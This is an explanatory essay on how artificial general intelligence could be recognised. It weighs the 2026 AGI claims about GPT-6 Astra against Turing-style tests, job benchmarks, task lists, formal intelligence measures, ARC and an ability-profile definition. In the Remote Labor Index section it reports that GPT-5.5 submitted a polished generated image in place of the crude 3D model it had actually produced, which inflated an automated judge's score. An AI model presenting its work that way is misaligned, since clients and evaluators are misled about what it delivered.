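# How to recognise artificial general intelligence, and why levels based on self-report or reflection are hard to validate

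## What would it mean to recognise artificial general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system with roughly the breadth and level of ability of a human being. A chess engine can only play chess, whereas an AGI could learn chess, bookkeeping and how to deal with an angry customer without its makers building a new program for each. Several AI companies have made AGI their stated goal, but researchers have never agreed on one definition or on a test for deciding whether a system qualifies.

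In September 2026 two of the AI industry's most prominent executives announced that AGI had arrived. On 3 September OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He told reporters he thought "we're there", but he also left readers to decide for themselves, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). A few days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The rest of his post, which appears in The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, was mostly about the number of Nvidia chips involved, with more than 100,000 for training Astra and another 400,000 on the way.

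The AGI Society, a research association with its own conference and journal, reviewed the public evidence a week after the launch. In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), it pointed out that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. It added that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists.

Brockman's claim was also vaguer than the headlines. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* noted that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. At the briefing, which Forlini (2026) covered in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, Brockman said AGI had come in bits and pieces and not in the one big moment he once predicted. He was vaguer still before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where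 he called AGI "this blurry thing" and said that the previous model, Astra, or the next one would cross most people's threshold for it. That is a forecast about what people will say, so testing it would mean polling them rather than examining Astra.

Huang had made a more definite claim in March, one that people could check in a way they cannot check his September statement. The podcaster Lex Fridman proposed a test for AGI, whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion, and Huang replied that AGI had already arrived (Fortune, 2026). The test is odd, and many people would reject it, but anyone who doubts Huang's answer can ask for an example of such a company.

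The sceptics' arguments had problems too. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age in *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that he was confident there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Such failures would be strong evidence against Astra being AGI if AGI means matching every human ability, but very weak evidence if it means doing most paid work. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told the same magazine that she does not believe Astra is AGI, because no definition or measurement is stable enough to judge it by. Strictly, that is a reason not to conclude either that Astra is AGI or that it isn't.

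### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud was the first person known to use the term "artificial general intelligence", in 1997. According to Red Hot Cyber's *The AGI Revolution*, he was then a graduate student at the University of Maryland who worried about what nanotechnology might do for weapons, and he gave a conference paper on the subject titled "Nanotechnology and International Security". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) reproduces his definition, which covers systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and that people could use in essentially any operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. The last part is a military planner's test of whether a system could take over the job.

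Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, independently came up with the same phrase in 2001 while suggesting a title for a book by Ben Goertzel. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published the book in 2007. Their definition differs from Gubrud's. It requires a system to handle many kinds of hard problems in many settings, to learn to deal with new ones that it knew nothing about when it was built, and to have "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control".

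Reflection has been part of the idea of artificial general intelligence from early on, so people who look for it in today's systems are not adding a new requirement. But it is harder to test than the ability to solve varied problems, which we can test by giving a system varied problems. The obvious way to find out whether a system understands itself is to ask it, but we would still need a way to check its answer.

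Goertzel and his colleagues used the term to rally support for their work. The 1990s were a lean time for AI, and people who talked about building real thinking machines got a reputation as cranks, he recalls in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Musser argues that the meaning has since changed. Many people now use AGI to mean something far above human ability, which the pioneers treated as a later stage, and some use it to mean consciousness. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, says this usage confuses the breadth of a system's abilities with their strength. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. On that reading AGI has existed for years, and he and Peter Norvig wrote in 2023 that it was already here. Joscha Bach, another of the pioneers, doesn't consider the same kind of machine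 general, because he thinks a truly intelligent system should not need the entire internet to learn what it knows. The two men disagree about which facts about these machines should qualify them as AGI, but hardly at all about the facts themselves.

Burnell, Legg and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that there is still no clear framework for measuring progress toward AGI, a quarter of a century after Legg suggested the name.

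### What a test measures

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing faced much the same difficulty with the word "intelligent", so he proposed a test in which a machine counts as intelligent if a person conversing with it cannot tell it from a human. Brockman told this story in his Stratechery interview and correctly called Turing's test an operational definition, meaning one that specifies what to measure and what result counts as meeting it.

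A driving test shows how such a definition works and how it goes wrong. The licensing authority cares about the ability to drive safely in every situation a driver will meet over the next forty years. Psychologists call a property like this, which nobody can observe directly, a construct. The examiner can observe markers of it, such as whether the learner checks the mirror before turning. The authority's operational definition might then be forty minutes on public roads with no serious faults and only a few small ones. This rule is workable, but everyone involved knows that meeting it is not the same as being a safe driver.

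We can then check the rule for reliability and construct validity. A test is reliable if the same learner would get the same result on another day with another examiner. Its construct validity is the degree to which a pass reflects the ability to drive safely. A test can be very reliable and have almost no construct validity. Suppose every examiner in town uses one route and every instructor knows it. Learners will rehearse that route and pass every time, whoever the examiner is, whether or not they can drive safely elsewhere. Markers can become less informative in a similar way. Once instructors know that examiners watch for mirror checks, they teach their pupils to turn their heads conspicuously, and the head-turning becomes weaker evidence that a pupil has seen a cyclist.

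Burnell and colleagues describe the same problems in tests of AI. If the test items, or close variants of them, were in the training data, the system has in effect practised the test. If it can answer questions meant to test reasoning from memory, a good score may not reflect reasoning. The same system can also give very different results when it repeats a task, especially one with many steps. Their proposed remedies include using private items that neither the system nor its developers have seen, and having an independent party audit both the tasks and the results.

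### What kind of candidate a language model is

Most current claims about AGI concern systems built around a large language model, and how such a model is trained affects what we can conclude from its behaviour. Developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text, mostly written by people. The training program compares each prediction with the actual next word and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that word more likely. After a vast number of repetitions, the model has learned grammar and, as Musser explains, considerable knowledge of the world, since predicting the end of a sentence about tides requires some information about the moon. Further training rewards answers that people or checking programs judge to be good. The finished model then runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its instructions, stores notes for it between steps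 and connects it to tools such as a web browser.

This makes it hard to say what is being tested. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting a model with the effect of its harness to deciding that a person has become more intelligent because somebody handed her a calculator. They recommend testing the whole system anyway, because outsiders often cannot separate the parts and because people will use the whole. That seems right, provided testers report the harness with the score. Business Standard reports that Astra got 62.7 per cent on one benchmark in a standard harness and 99.9 per cent in another that let it keep its reasoning between moves. The AGI Society found a related confusion in the September claims. Days after those claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in the mathematics of fluids. The proposed proof came from a stronger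 internal model, and Astra was used only to formalise and verify it. A laboratory's combined results may therefore cover more than any one of its models can do.

The training text also contains many passages in which people announce that they have solved a problem, notice their own mistakes, or say what they want to do next. A model that learned to continue such passages can write new ones on demand. A given passage may reflect something real, but the words alone are weak evidence that it does. Three of the most tempting markers of general intelligence consist largely of such words: a system's claim to have solved a problem, its written reflection on its own thinking, and its declared choice of a goal.

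### How much a sign is worth

There is a standard way to say how cheap. Take some claim, for example that a learner can drive safely, and some piece of evidence, for example that she passed. Ask how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how probable it would be if the claim were false. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and it tells a careful person how far to move:

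posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

The prior odds are the odds one gave the claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds one should give it afterwards. The vertical bar means "if".

Suppose half of all learners are safe drivers, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. On unfamiliar roads, 90 per cent of safe learners pass the test and 30 per cent of unsafe ones do. The ratio is 3, so a pass raises the odds to 3 to 1 and the chance that the learner is safe from 50 to 75 per cent. On a route that everyone has rehearsed, 90 per cent of safe learners still pass, but so do 85 per cent of unsafe ones. The ratio falls to about 1.06, and a pass raises the chance that the learner is safe to only 51 per cent. The pass is weaker evidence because more unsafe learners pass, and people forget to consider that rate when a performance impresses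 them.

A marker that is easy to simulate therefore has a likelihood ratio near 1. Suppose a model that examines its own reasoning would write "I see an error in my second step", and a model that merely continues human-sounding text would write it nearly as often. Reading the sentence should then barely change the estimated odds that the model examines its reasoning, in either direction. Collecting a hundred such sentences does not help much, because the ratios can be multiplied only when each piece of evidence adds new information, and a hundred fluent self-criticisms may all have the same source in the training text. A better experiment would use a situation in which a system without the ability would probably fail, which lowers the denominator of the ratio.

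The formula also separates disagreement about the starting odds from disagreement about the strength of the evidence. Suppose two people agree that the evidence has a ratio of 3. The one who starts with odds of 1 to 99 that a system is AGI ends at 3 to 99, or about 3 per cent, while the one who starts at even odds ends at 75 per cent. They are still far apart, but neither has mishandled the evidence.

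The same calculation applies to the executives' statements. A company president with a new model to launch has reasons to speak of an AGI era whether or not one has begun. Huang's customers buy chips to build these models, a point TechSpot makes in its headline, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Both men may be sincere, and they may be right, but their statements are weak evidence because they might well have made them even if AGI had not arrived.

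The economist Basil Halperin prefers to look for signs of AGI in real interest rates, the rates left after inflation. He reasons in Fortune (2026) that if investors expected AGI to speed up growth, each extra percentage point of growth should add roughly a point to real rates, so growth of 10 per cent would mean real rates of around 10 per cent. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, and he attributes part of that rise to technology companies' spending on data centres. Interest rates are much harder to fake than a claim at a press briefing, but they have a validity problem because they reflect what investors expect of the economy. A machine could match human beings across the board for years without changing interest rates if it cost too much to run or if regulators kept it out of most jobs.

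## Which definitions ask what a system can achieve?

The most direct way to look for AGI is to choose something a human-level machine should be able to do, then test whether any machine can do it. How the machine does it doesn't matter under this approach, so a system that has memorised large amounts of text counts as much as one that learns quickly. Definitions based on range of ability or speed of learning would separate the two. The chosen achievement has usually been passing for a person in conversation, doing people's jobs, or completing a list of hard tasks.

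### Passing for a person

Turing's test is a game with three players. An interrogator types messages to two witnesses, a person and a machine, and each tries to convince the interrogator that it is the human. If interrogators could not reliably pick out the person, Turing argued, we would have no grounds for calling the person intelligent but not the machine. He also expected the game to test a wide range of abilities, because an interrogator could ask about almost anything. He suggested that a game last five minutes but did not specify who the interrogators should be.

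For a long time no machine came close to winning the imitation game. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reports that the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest based on the game, ended in 2020 without awarding its grand prize.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the three-player game with 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decided which was the human. One machine was ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules. The others were language models, some of which were given a persona, meaning instructions to play a particular character. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human.

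| Machine | Students | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators who guess at random will choose the machine half the time, so Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if its rate was not significantly below 50 per cent. By this standard, any machine could pass if the interrogators were not paying attention. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to rule that out, and interrogators chose it only 23 per cent of the time, which suggests that they were paying enough attention to spot a weak machine. GPT-4.5 with the persona did more than pass, since interrogators in both groups chose it significantly more often than the real person.

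The gap between 73 and 36 per cent is harder to interpret. Even without the persona, GPT-4.5 was told that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. The persona was a 19-year-old introvert who likes video games, mostly answers in fewer than five words, never ends a sentence with a full stop and doesn't pretend to know much about the world. Adding it doubled the success rate, although it doesn't make a model better at reasoning.

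Jones and Bergen argue that it doesn't matter whether the credit belongs to the model or to the people who wrote the prompt, because taking on a new manner easily is part of a model's flexibility. They also argue that simple tricks cannot explain the whole result, since the machine has to seem more human than the real person in the other window. Both points are fair, but they don't make the game a test of intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Not knowing something was one of the best clues that a witness was human. Some people even judged ELIZA to be human because it was rude and they didn't expect an AI to be. A machine can lose by knowing too much, so winning mostly shows that it can seem human, as Jones and Bergen also conclude. When the AGI Society compared Astra with the proposed tests in September,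 it could cite only earlier GPT models for this test.

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). As in Turing's test, the judge is free to choose the challenges, but the machine does not have to pass as human. The candidate gets a computer with internet access, a browser and Zoom, as a remote worker would, and the judge designs several days of work. For instance, the candidate might train as a call-centre operator, then take calls and receive feedback. A machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

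Ng uses a judge mainly because developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to any fixed set of questions, whereas nobody can rehearse for a job that the judge hasn't yet revealed. This gives the test an advantage over most benchmarks. But Ng does not say how many judges or jobs the test needs. A machine that passes after one week in a call centre has shown only that it can do call-centre work. A pass would be strong evidence of generality only if the test covered many unrelated jobs, which would be slow and expensive at several days each.

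### Doing people's jobs

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This wording is loose enough that people already disagree about whether such a system exists. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter *Planned Obsolescence*, reports that the writer Dean Ball thought Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at least met OpenAI's definition. She disagreed, partly because the model could not yet run a vending machine profitably.

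"Most" could refer to tasks, jobs or money, and the choice can change whether a system meets the definition. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers 240 real freelance projects, from architecture to animation, with a median price of $200 and a combined price of about $144,000. A machine that could do only the cheaper half would do 50 per cent of the work by count but at most about a sixth by value, because a few expensive projects account for most of the money.

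"Outperform" doesn't specify whether the machine has to beat an average worker or an excellent one, or whether matching them is enough. What counts as "valuable" also changes, since the value of work depends on who else can do it. If machines translate contracts for pennies, translation shrinks as a share of paid work, even though the machines have not improved. There are already signs of such change in OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, which found that demand for freelance services is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets. A careful version of the charter's definition would therefore have to specify a set of work from a particular year.

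The charter's wording covers what systems can do and does not require that any firm use them. That seems the better reading, because otherwise a licensing law could stop a capable system from counting as AGI. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) points out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, so adoption figures lag behind ability. The paper instead tests ability directly, and Patwardhan, a researcher at OpenAI, described the result as "a key way for us to measure progress towards our goal of AGI" in Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025).

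GDPval covers 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and each task would take an expert seven hours on average. Other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by a human and a model and said which was better. On a subset of 220 tasks, they rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the human's 47.6 per cent of the time. In updated results, several models scored above 50 per cent, and the best reached roughly 74 per cent.

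The 74 per cent figure includes draws as well as wins, and the graders agreed with one another only 71 per cent of the time. The tasks are also better specified than a real job, because the instructions contain everything the worker needs to know and nobody has to phone a client or find out what the boss wants. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that models did worse when they had less context. The tasks also exclude physical work.

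The Remote Labor Index resembles hiring someone more closely. Each project includes the client's original brief and files, and trained human graders compare the machine's work with what a freelancer delivered. The lowest of the three possible marks means a reasonable client would reject the work, and the other two mean it is at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that receive one of the two higher marks. The best system's rate was 2.5 per cent in October 2025. Anthropic's Fable 5 has since reached 15.8 per cent, with Opus 4.8 at 8.3 and GPT-5.5 at 6.3, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

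Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that graders agreed 94.4 per cent of the time, but this is weak evidence that they judged well, because nearly all the work was bad. Two people who each rejected 97.5 per cent of projects at random would agree about 95 per cent of the time. Human graders still did much better than the automated judge that the Center for AI Safety tried. That judge put GPT-5.5 at 17.9 per cent, almost three times the human figure. GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that came from an image generator, while the 3D model it was supposed to show was a crude, untextured lump. Catching this required opening the 3D file, and automated judges are still poor at operating that kind of software.

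The same model can score very differently on the two tests. GPT-5 came second on GDPval in 2025 but completed only 1.67 per cent of the freelance projects. The freelance scores predate Astra, and other evidence about Astra's work is mixed. On its own adaptation of GDPval, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Astra about 45 Elo points below OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which means Astra would be expected to lose about 56 per cent of head-to-head comparisons. Astra also took far fewer steps per task, which may partly explain the gap. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 professional tasks with checkable outcomes, Astra passed 42.6 per cent and the leading model passed 45.9 per cent. None of these results establishes that any system meets the charter's definition, and the freelance results are fairly strong evidence that the models tested on those projects did not.

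Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed a "modern Turing test" that judges an AI by its commercial success. The AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million by thinking up a product, planning an online business, finding a manufacturer and selling the product, according to Fortune (2023). By January 2026 he had added that it must do so legally, according to *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026).

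Hackaday objected that most people would fail Suleyman's test, while a spreadsheet that picked mutual funds would pass it given enough time. At 7 per cent a year the spreadsheet would need about 34 years, so the test needs a deadline. It also needs many attempts, because an AI that staked everything on a fair bet at nine to one would make its million one time in ten, and that success would probably be the one we heard about. Suleyman's best reply is that he isn't trying to define AGI. He calls his target "artificial capable intelligence", a nearer goal that Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again* describes as the ability to set goals and achieve complex tasks with little human help. A repeated test with a deadline would be quite good for that purpose, but failing it would be weak evidence that a system lacks human-level ability, because most humans would fail it too.

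### Getting through a list

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known sceptic of generative AI, prefers lists. Marcus (2022) drafted a $100,000 bet against Elon Musk's optimism about AI, with five benchmarks of which AGI would have to clear three. In December 2024 he made a longer list with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on ten tasks and a pass mark of eight:

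1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books.
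8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays.
9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries.
10. Convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage have bet on whether AI can complete eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, as decided by a panel of judges. Using a separate system for each task doesn't count, but some tailoring is allowed if it takes only about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. If AI succeeds, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if it doesn't, Brundage gives $20,000. Both regard eight successes as strong evidence that AI has achieved the "general" part of AGI.

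To succeed at eight of the ten tasks, a system must manage at least one of the three that involve a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel. Almost every human who has ever lived would fail. One reader commented under the post that these tasks verge on superintelligence. Marcus and Brundage could reply that they offered eight successes as enough to show generality, and never said that a lower score would disprove it.

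It therefore matters which tasks a system fails. Most professors cannot write a Nobel-calibre paper, but nearly every adult can follow an ordinary film. AGI is supposed to have human breadth, so even one clear failure at such an everyday task counts against a system. Successes are less informative, because passing ten tasks leaves thousands of others untried and developers can train for the tasks on the list.

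Suppose a truly general system would pass the film task 95 per cent of the time, and a narrower system that had practised on films would pass 60 per cent of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 95 to 60, or about 1.6 in favour of generality. A failure has a ratio of 5 to 40, which is 8 to 1 against. The numbers are invented, but the imbalance will appear whenever general systems nearly always succeed and practised narrow ones often do. It does depend on a fair trial, since a system may also fail because its harness was bad or because nobody bothered to set it up properly. (Marcus and Brundage allow for this by letting the judges credit a task that is feasible even if no one has attempted it.)

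Cotra's milestone is far more demanding than anything on the list. She tries to avoid the term AGI and proposes looking for "a completely self-sufficient AI population", meaning AIs that could keep copying themselves indefinitely even if every human died. They would have to keep the power on and repair the buildings around their chips. To grow, they would have to use robots to mine high-purity quartz, make silicon wafers from it, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. Eventually they would need new science to get around shortages.

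An obvious objection is that nobody can run this test. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AIs do most of the work, a few people remain, and it is unclear whether those people are replaceable. Unlike the charter's definition, the milestone also depends on deployment. AIs might be able to run power stations while humans still run all of them, and the AI population would then miss the milestone because the robots weren't in place. Cotra regards this dependence as an advantage. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own production within a couple of years of being able to, and thinks anyone who doubts that disagrees substantially with her about the future, not just about a word.

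Cotra's milestone would be much too strict as a definition of AGI, since a machine could match a person at every desk job and still be unable to mine quartz. It works better as a forecasting target. At the start of 2026, she thought a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She expected many people who say that AGI is already here to find her forecast absolutely crazy.

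## Which definitions measure range of ability or speed of learning?

Testing a machine on a list of tasks doesn't show whether it has practised those tasks or could learn almost anything. Some researchers therefore define intelligence by the range of situations a system can handle, or by how little experience it needs to handle a new one. Others use psychology to divide human thinking into separate abilities, then test a machine on each.

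### Every environment at once

Six years after suggesting the name AGI, Shane Legg co-wrote *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which gives a formula for intelligence. The paper draws on well-known definitions of human intelligence and defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to each action with an observation and a numerical reward. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and rewards the agent for correctly guessing the number of heads, so the best strategy is always to guess one head.

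The formula adds up how well an agent does in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over all environments μ

- π is the agent, and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is its score.
- μ is an environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate, so it has infinitely many terms.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
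- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment of 10 bits counts about a thousand times as much as one of 20.

An infinite list of environments needs unequal weights, or the sum would have no limit. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. Someone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 will say 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but that answer is wrong on an IQ test.

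For very simple agents, the measure gives the results a measure of generality should. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it was superb at chess but useless in nearly every other environment. A crude program that records which actions earned rewards and usually repeats the best one scores higher. If someone had changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still have been a formidable opponent, but Deep Blue would have needed its engineers to adapt it.

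Nobody can calculate the score, because it depends on K, which is uncomputable. To confirm that a program is the shortest that produces a given result, we would have to run every shorter program. Some of these run forever, and Turing proved that no general method can tell which. Finding a 500-bit program for an environment shows that its complexity is at most 500 bits, but in general we cannot rule out a shorter program. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this and presented their formula as a definition, not a practical test. They suggested that a test could approximate it by trying the agent in a random sample of environments.

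Even if we could calculate K, its value would depend on the reference machine, the idealised computer whose language the program is written in. Switching machines changes K by no more than a fixed amount, the length of a translator between them, but a translator of 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter accepted that a switch could change which of two agents scores higher, though they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

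Leike and Hutter (2015) later showed, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, that an agent's score can depend almost entirely on the choice of reference machine. They describe an environment in which the agent's first action brings either full reward for ever or none, then choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight. Whatever else it can do, an agent scores above 0.999 if it happens to choose correctly and below 0.001 if it doesn't. By similar means they prove that AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on one machine, can score close to the minimum on another, and that an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum.

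Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are unnatural, but they point out that nobody has managed to define a natural one. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine doesn't help, since somebody still has to choose the standard. The proof shows that the formula alone cannot rank two agents, but not that every reasonable choice of machine gives silly results.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) also objects that the score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. An agent could perform badly in nearly every environment and still lose very little of its score. That may be acceptable for a general theory of intelligence, but AGI is supposed to match human beings, and the formula doesn't give a human score to match. Legg and Hutter did not know how a person would score. They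 thought some learning algorithms might score about as well as a person, because so much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

### A version that can run

José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, two researchers who study the measurement of intelligence, proposed a computable version in 2010. It builds on a different kind of complexity, due to the mathematician Leonid Levin, which *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) defines as follows:

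Kt(x) = the smallest value of (length of program + log of its running time), over all programs that produce x

Including running time in the cost makes the search finite. Suppose someone has found a program of 100 bits that produces x in about a million steps. Its cost is its length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time, or about 100 + 20 = 120. Any program that is longer than 120 bits or runs for more than 2^120 steps must cost more, so we can discard it. The search may still take extremely long, but it no longer involves waiting for programs that never finish.

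According to *An architecture for the evaluation of intelligent systems* (2011), Hernández-Orallo and Dowe used a variant of Kt under which each exchange between agent and environment ends quickly. They wanted an "anytime" test, which an examiner could stop at any point and still get an estimate, though longer tests would give better estimates.

Hernández-Orallo had already used Levin's idea in the C-test, in which people or machines continue sequences of letters. Short programs generate the sequences, and the complexity of a sequence sets its difficulty. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) says this was then the only formal definition of intelligence that had produced a usable test, but also reports the criticism that the test is static. The letters don't react to the candidate, so the C-test covers much less than Legg and Hutter's environments. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) introduces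 a new C-test for language models. All these tests solve the problem of computing K, but they still depend on the choice of programming language.

### Learning more from less

Legg and Hutter's formula has a loophole because it places no restrictions on how an agent works inside. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent could score very well by memorising what AIXI would do for a fixed number of initial steps, provided that later rewards carry little weight. Such an agent would be a gigantic table of answers. Nobody could build a table that covers every environment, but one that covers a benchmark is quite possible.

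In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough built-in knowledge or enough practice. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising.

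Learning a language shows why the definition needs to account for prior knowledge, experience and difficulty of generalisation. Suppose two students get the same mark in a Portuguese exam after a year. If one of them already spoke Spanish, her mark is weaker evidence of how well she learns, because she started with more prior knowledge. If the other studied for 1,000 hours and she studied for 100, his greater experience counts against him. If the exam contained only sentences from the textbook, neither student had to generalise very far, and a conversation with a stranger in Portuguese would have tested both of them better.

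At the core of Chollet's formula is a fraction:

generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

The full version averages this over tasks and over the ways a system might train for them. A system scores well if it becomes good at tasks that differ a lot from what it has seen, starting from little knowledge and after little practice. This explains how Joscha Bach could refuse to describe a model that needed to train on the entire internet as general. Its skills are broad, but the amount of training data makes the denominator very large.

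Chollet also created a series of puzzles called ARC-AGI to test this kind of efficiency. In the early versions, the candidate sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, replaces the grids with small games without instructions. The candidate has to play them to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it.

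ARC-AGI-3 scores a system on how many actions it uses, relative to humans, to complete the levels of a game. Suppose people need about 40 actions to finish a level, and one system also takes 40 while another takes 400. A test of achievement would treat the two systems as equal because both finished the level. ARC-AGI-3 scores the second system much lower because it needed ten times as much experience to learn the same thing.

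This is a clever way to measure part of Chollet's definition. The number of actions a system takes is a fair measure of its experience inside the game, but it doesn't measure how many similar games the system met in training or how much computing it did between actions. Keeping the test games hidden reduces the first problem but doesn't remove it, because a developer can produce thousands of games in the same style for training. The comparison with humans has a similar gap, because adults bring decades of experience to a new game and the comparison doesn't adjust for it. This is also the benchmark on which a change of harness made so much difference to Astra.

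Chollet, like Legg and Hutter, took his formal definition from the mathematics of program length. *Artificiality's First Exam* argues that this mathematics plays no operative role in his test, ARC, and that the newer variants of ARC are converging on the old idea of evaluating AI with video games. A high score on those variants is therefore good evidence that a system learns unfamiliar games quickly. To conclude that it learns quickly in general, we would need similar evidence from other kinds of task, such as learning a trade or a language.

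### Ten abilities and one score

Psychologists have worked for over a century on a related problem, how to map human abilities. They give many people a variety of tests and look for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If those who remember long lists of words also remember long strings of digits, the two tests may draw on one underlying ability. They call this method factor analysis, and the best-supported map it has produced is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after three of its contributors.

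*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts an AI as AGI if its thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. It scores an AI on ten broad abilities, mostly taken from the theory, each worth 10 points out of 100.

| Ability (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
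| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reverse a list after adding a number to it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
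| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk; repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React quickly to a picture or a sound | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The profile is jagged, strong in some abilities and very weak in others. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination that would indicate a neurological disorder in a person.

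The totals are less precise than they look. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks that people can grade by hand, not a fixed set of questions, and they expect graders' estimates to differ. This makes it harder to prepare for the test, but also harder to repeat it exactly.

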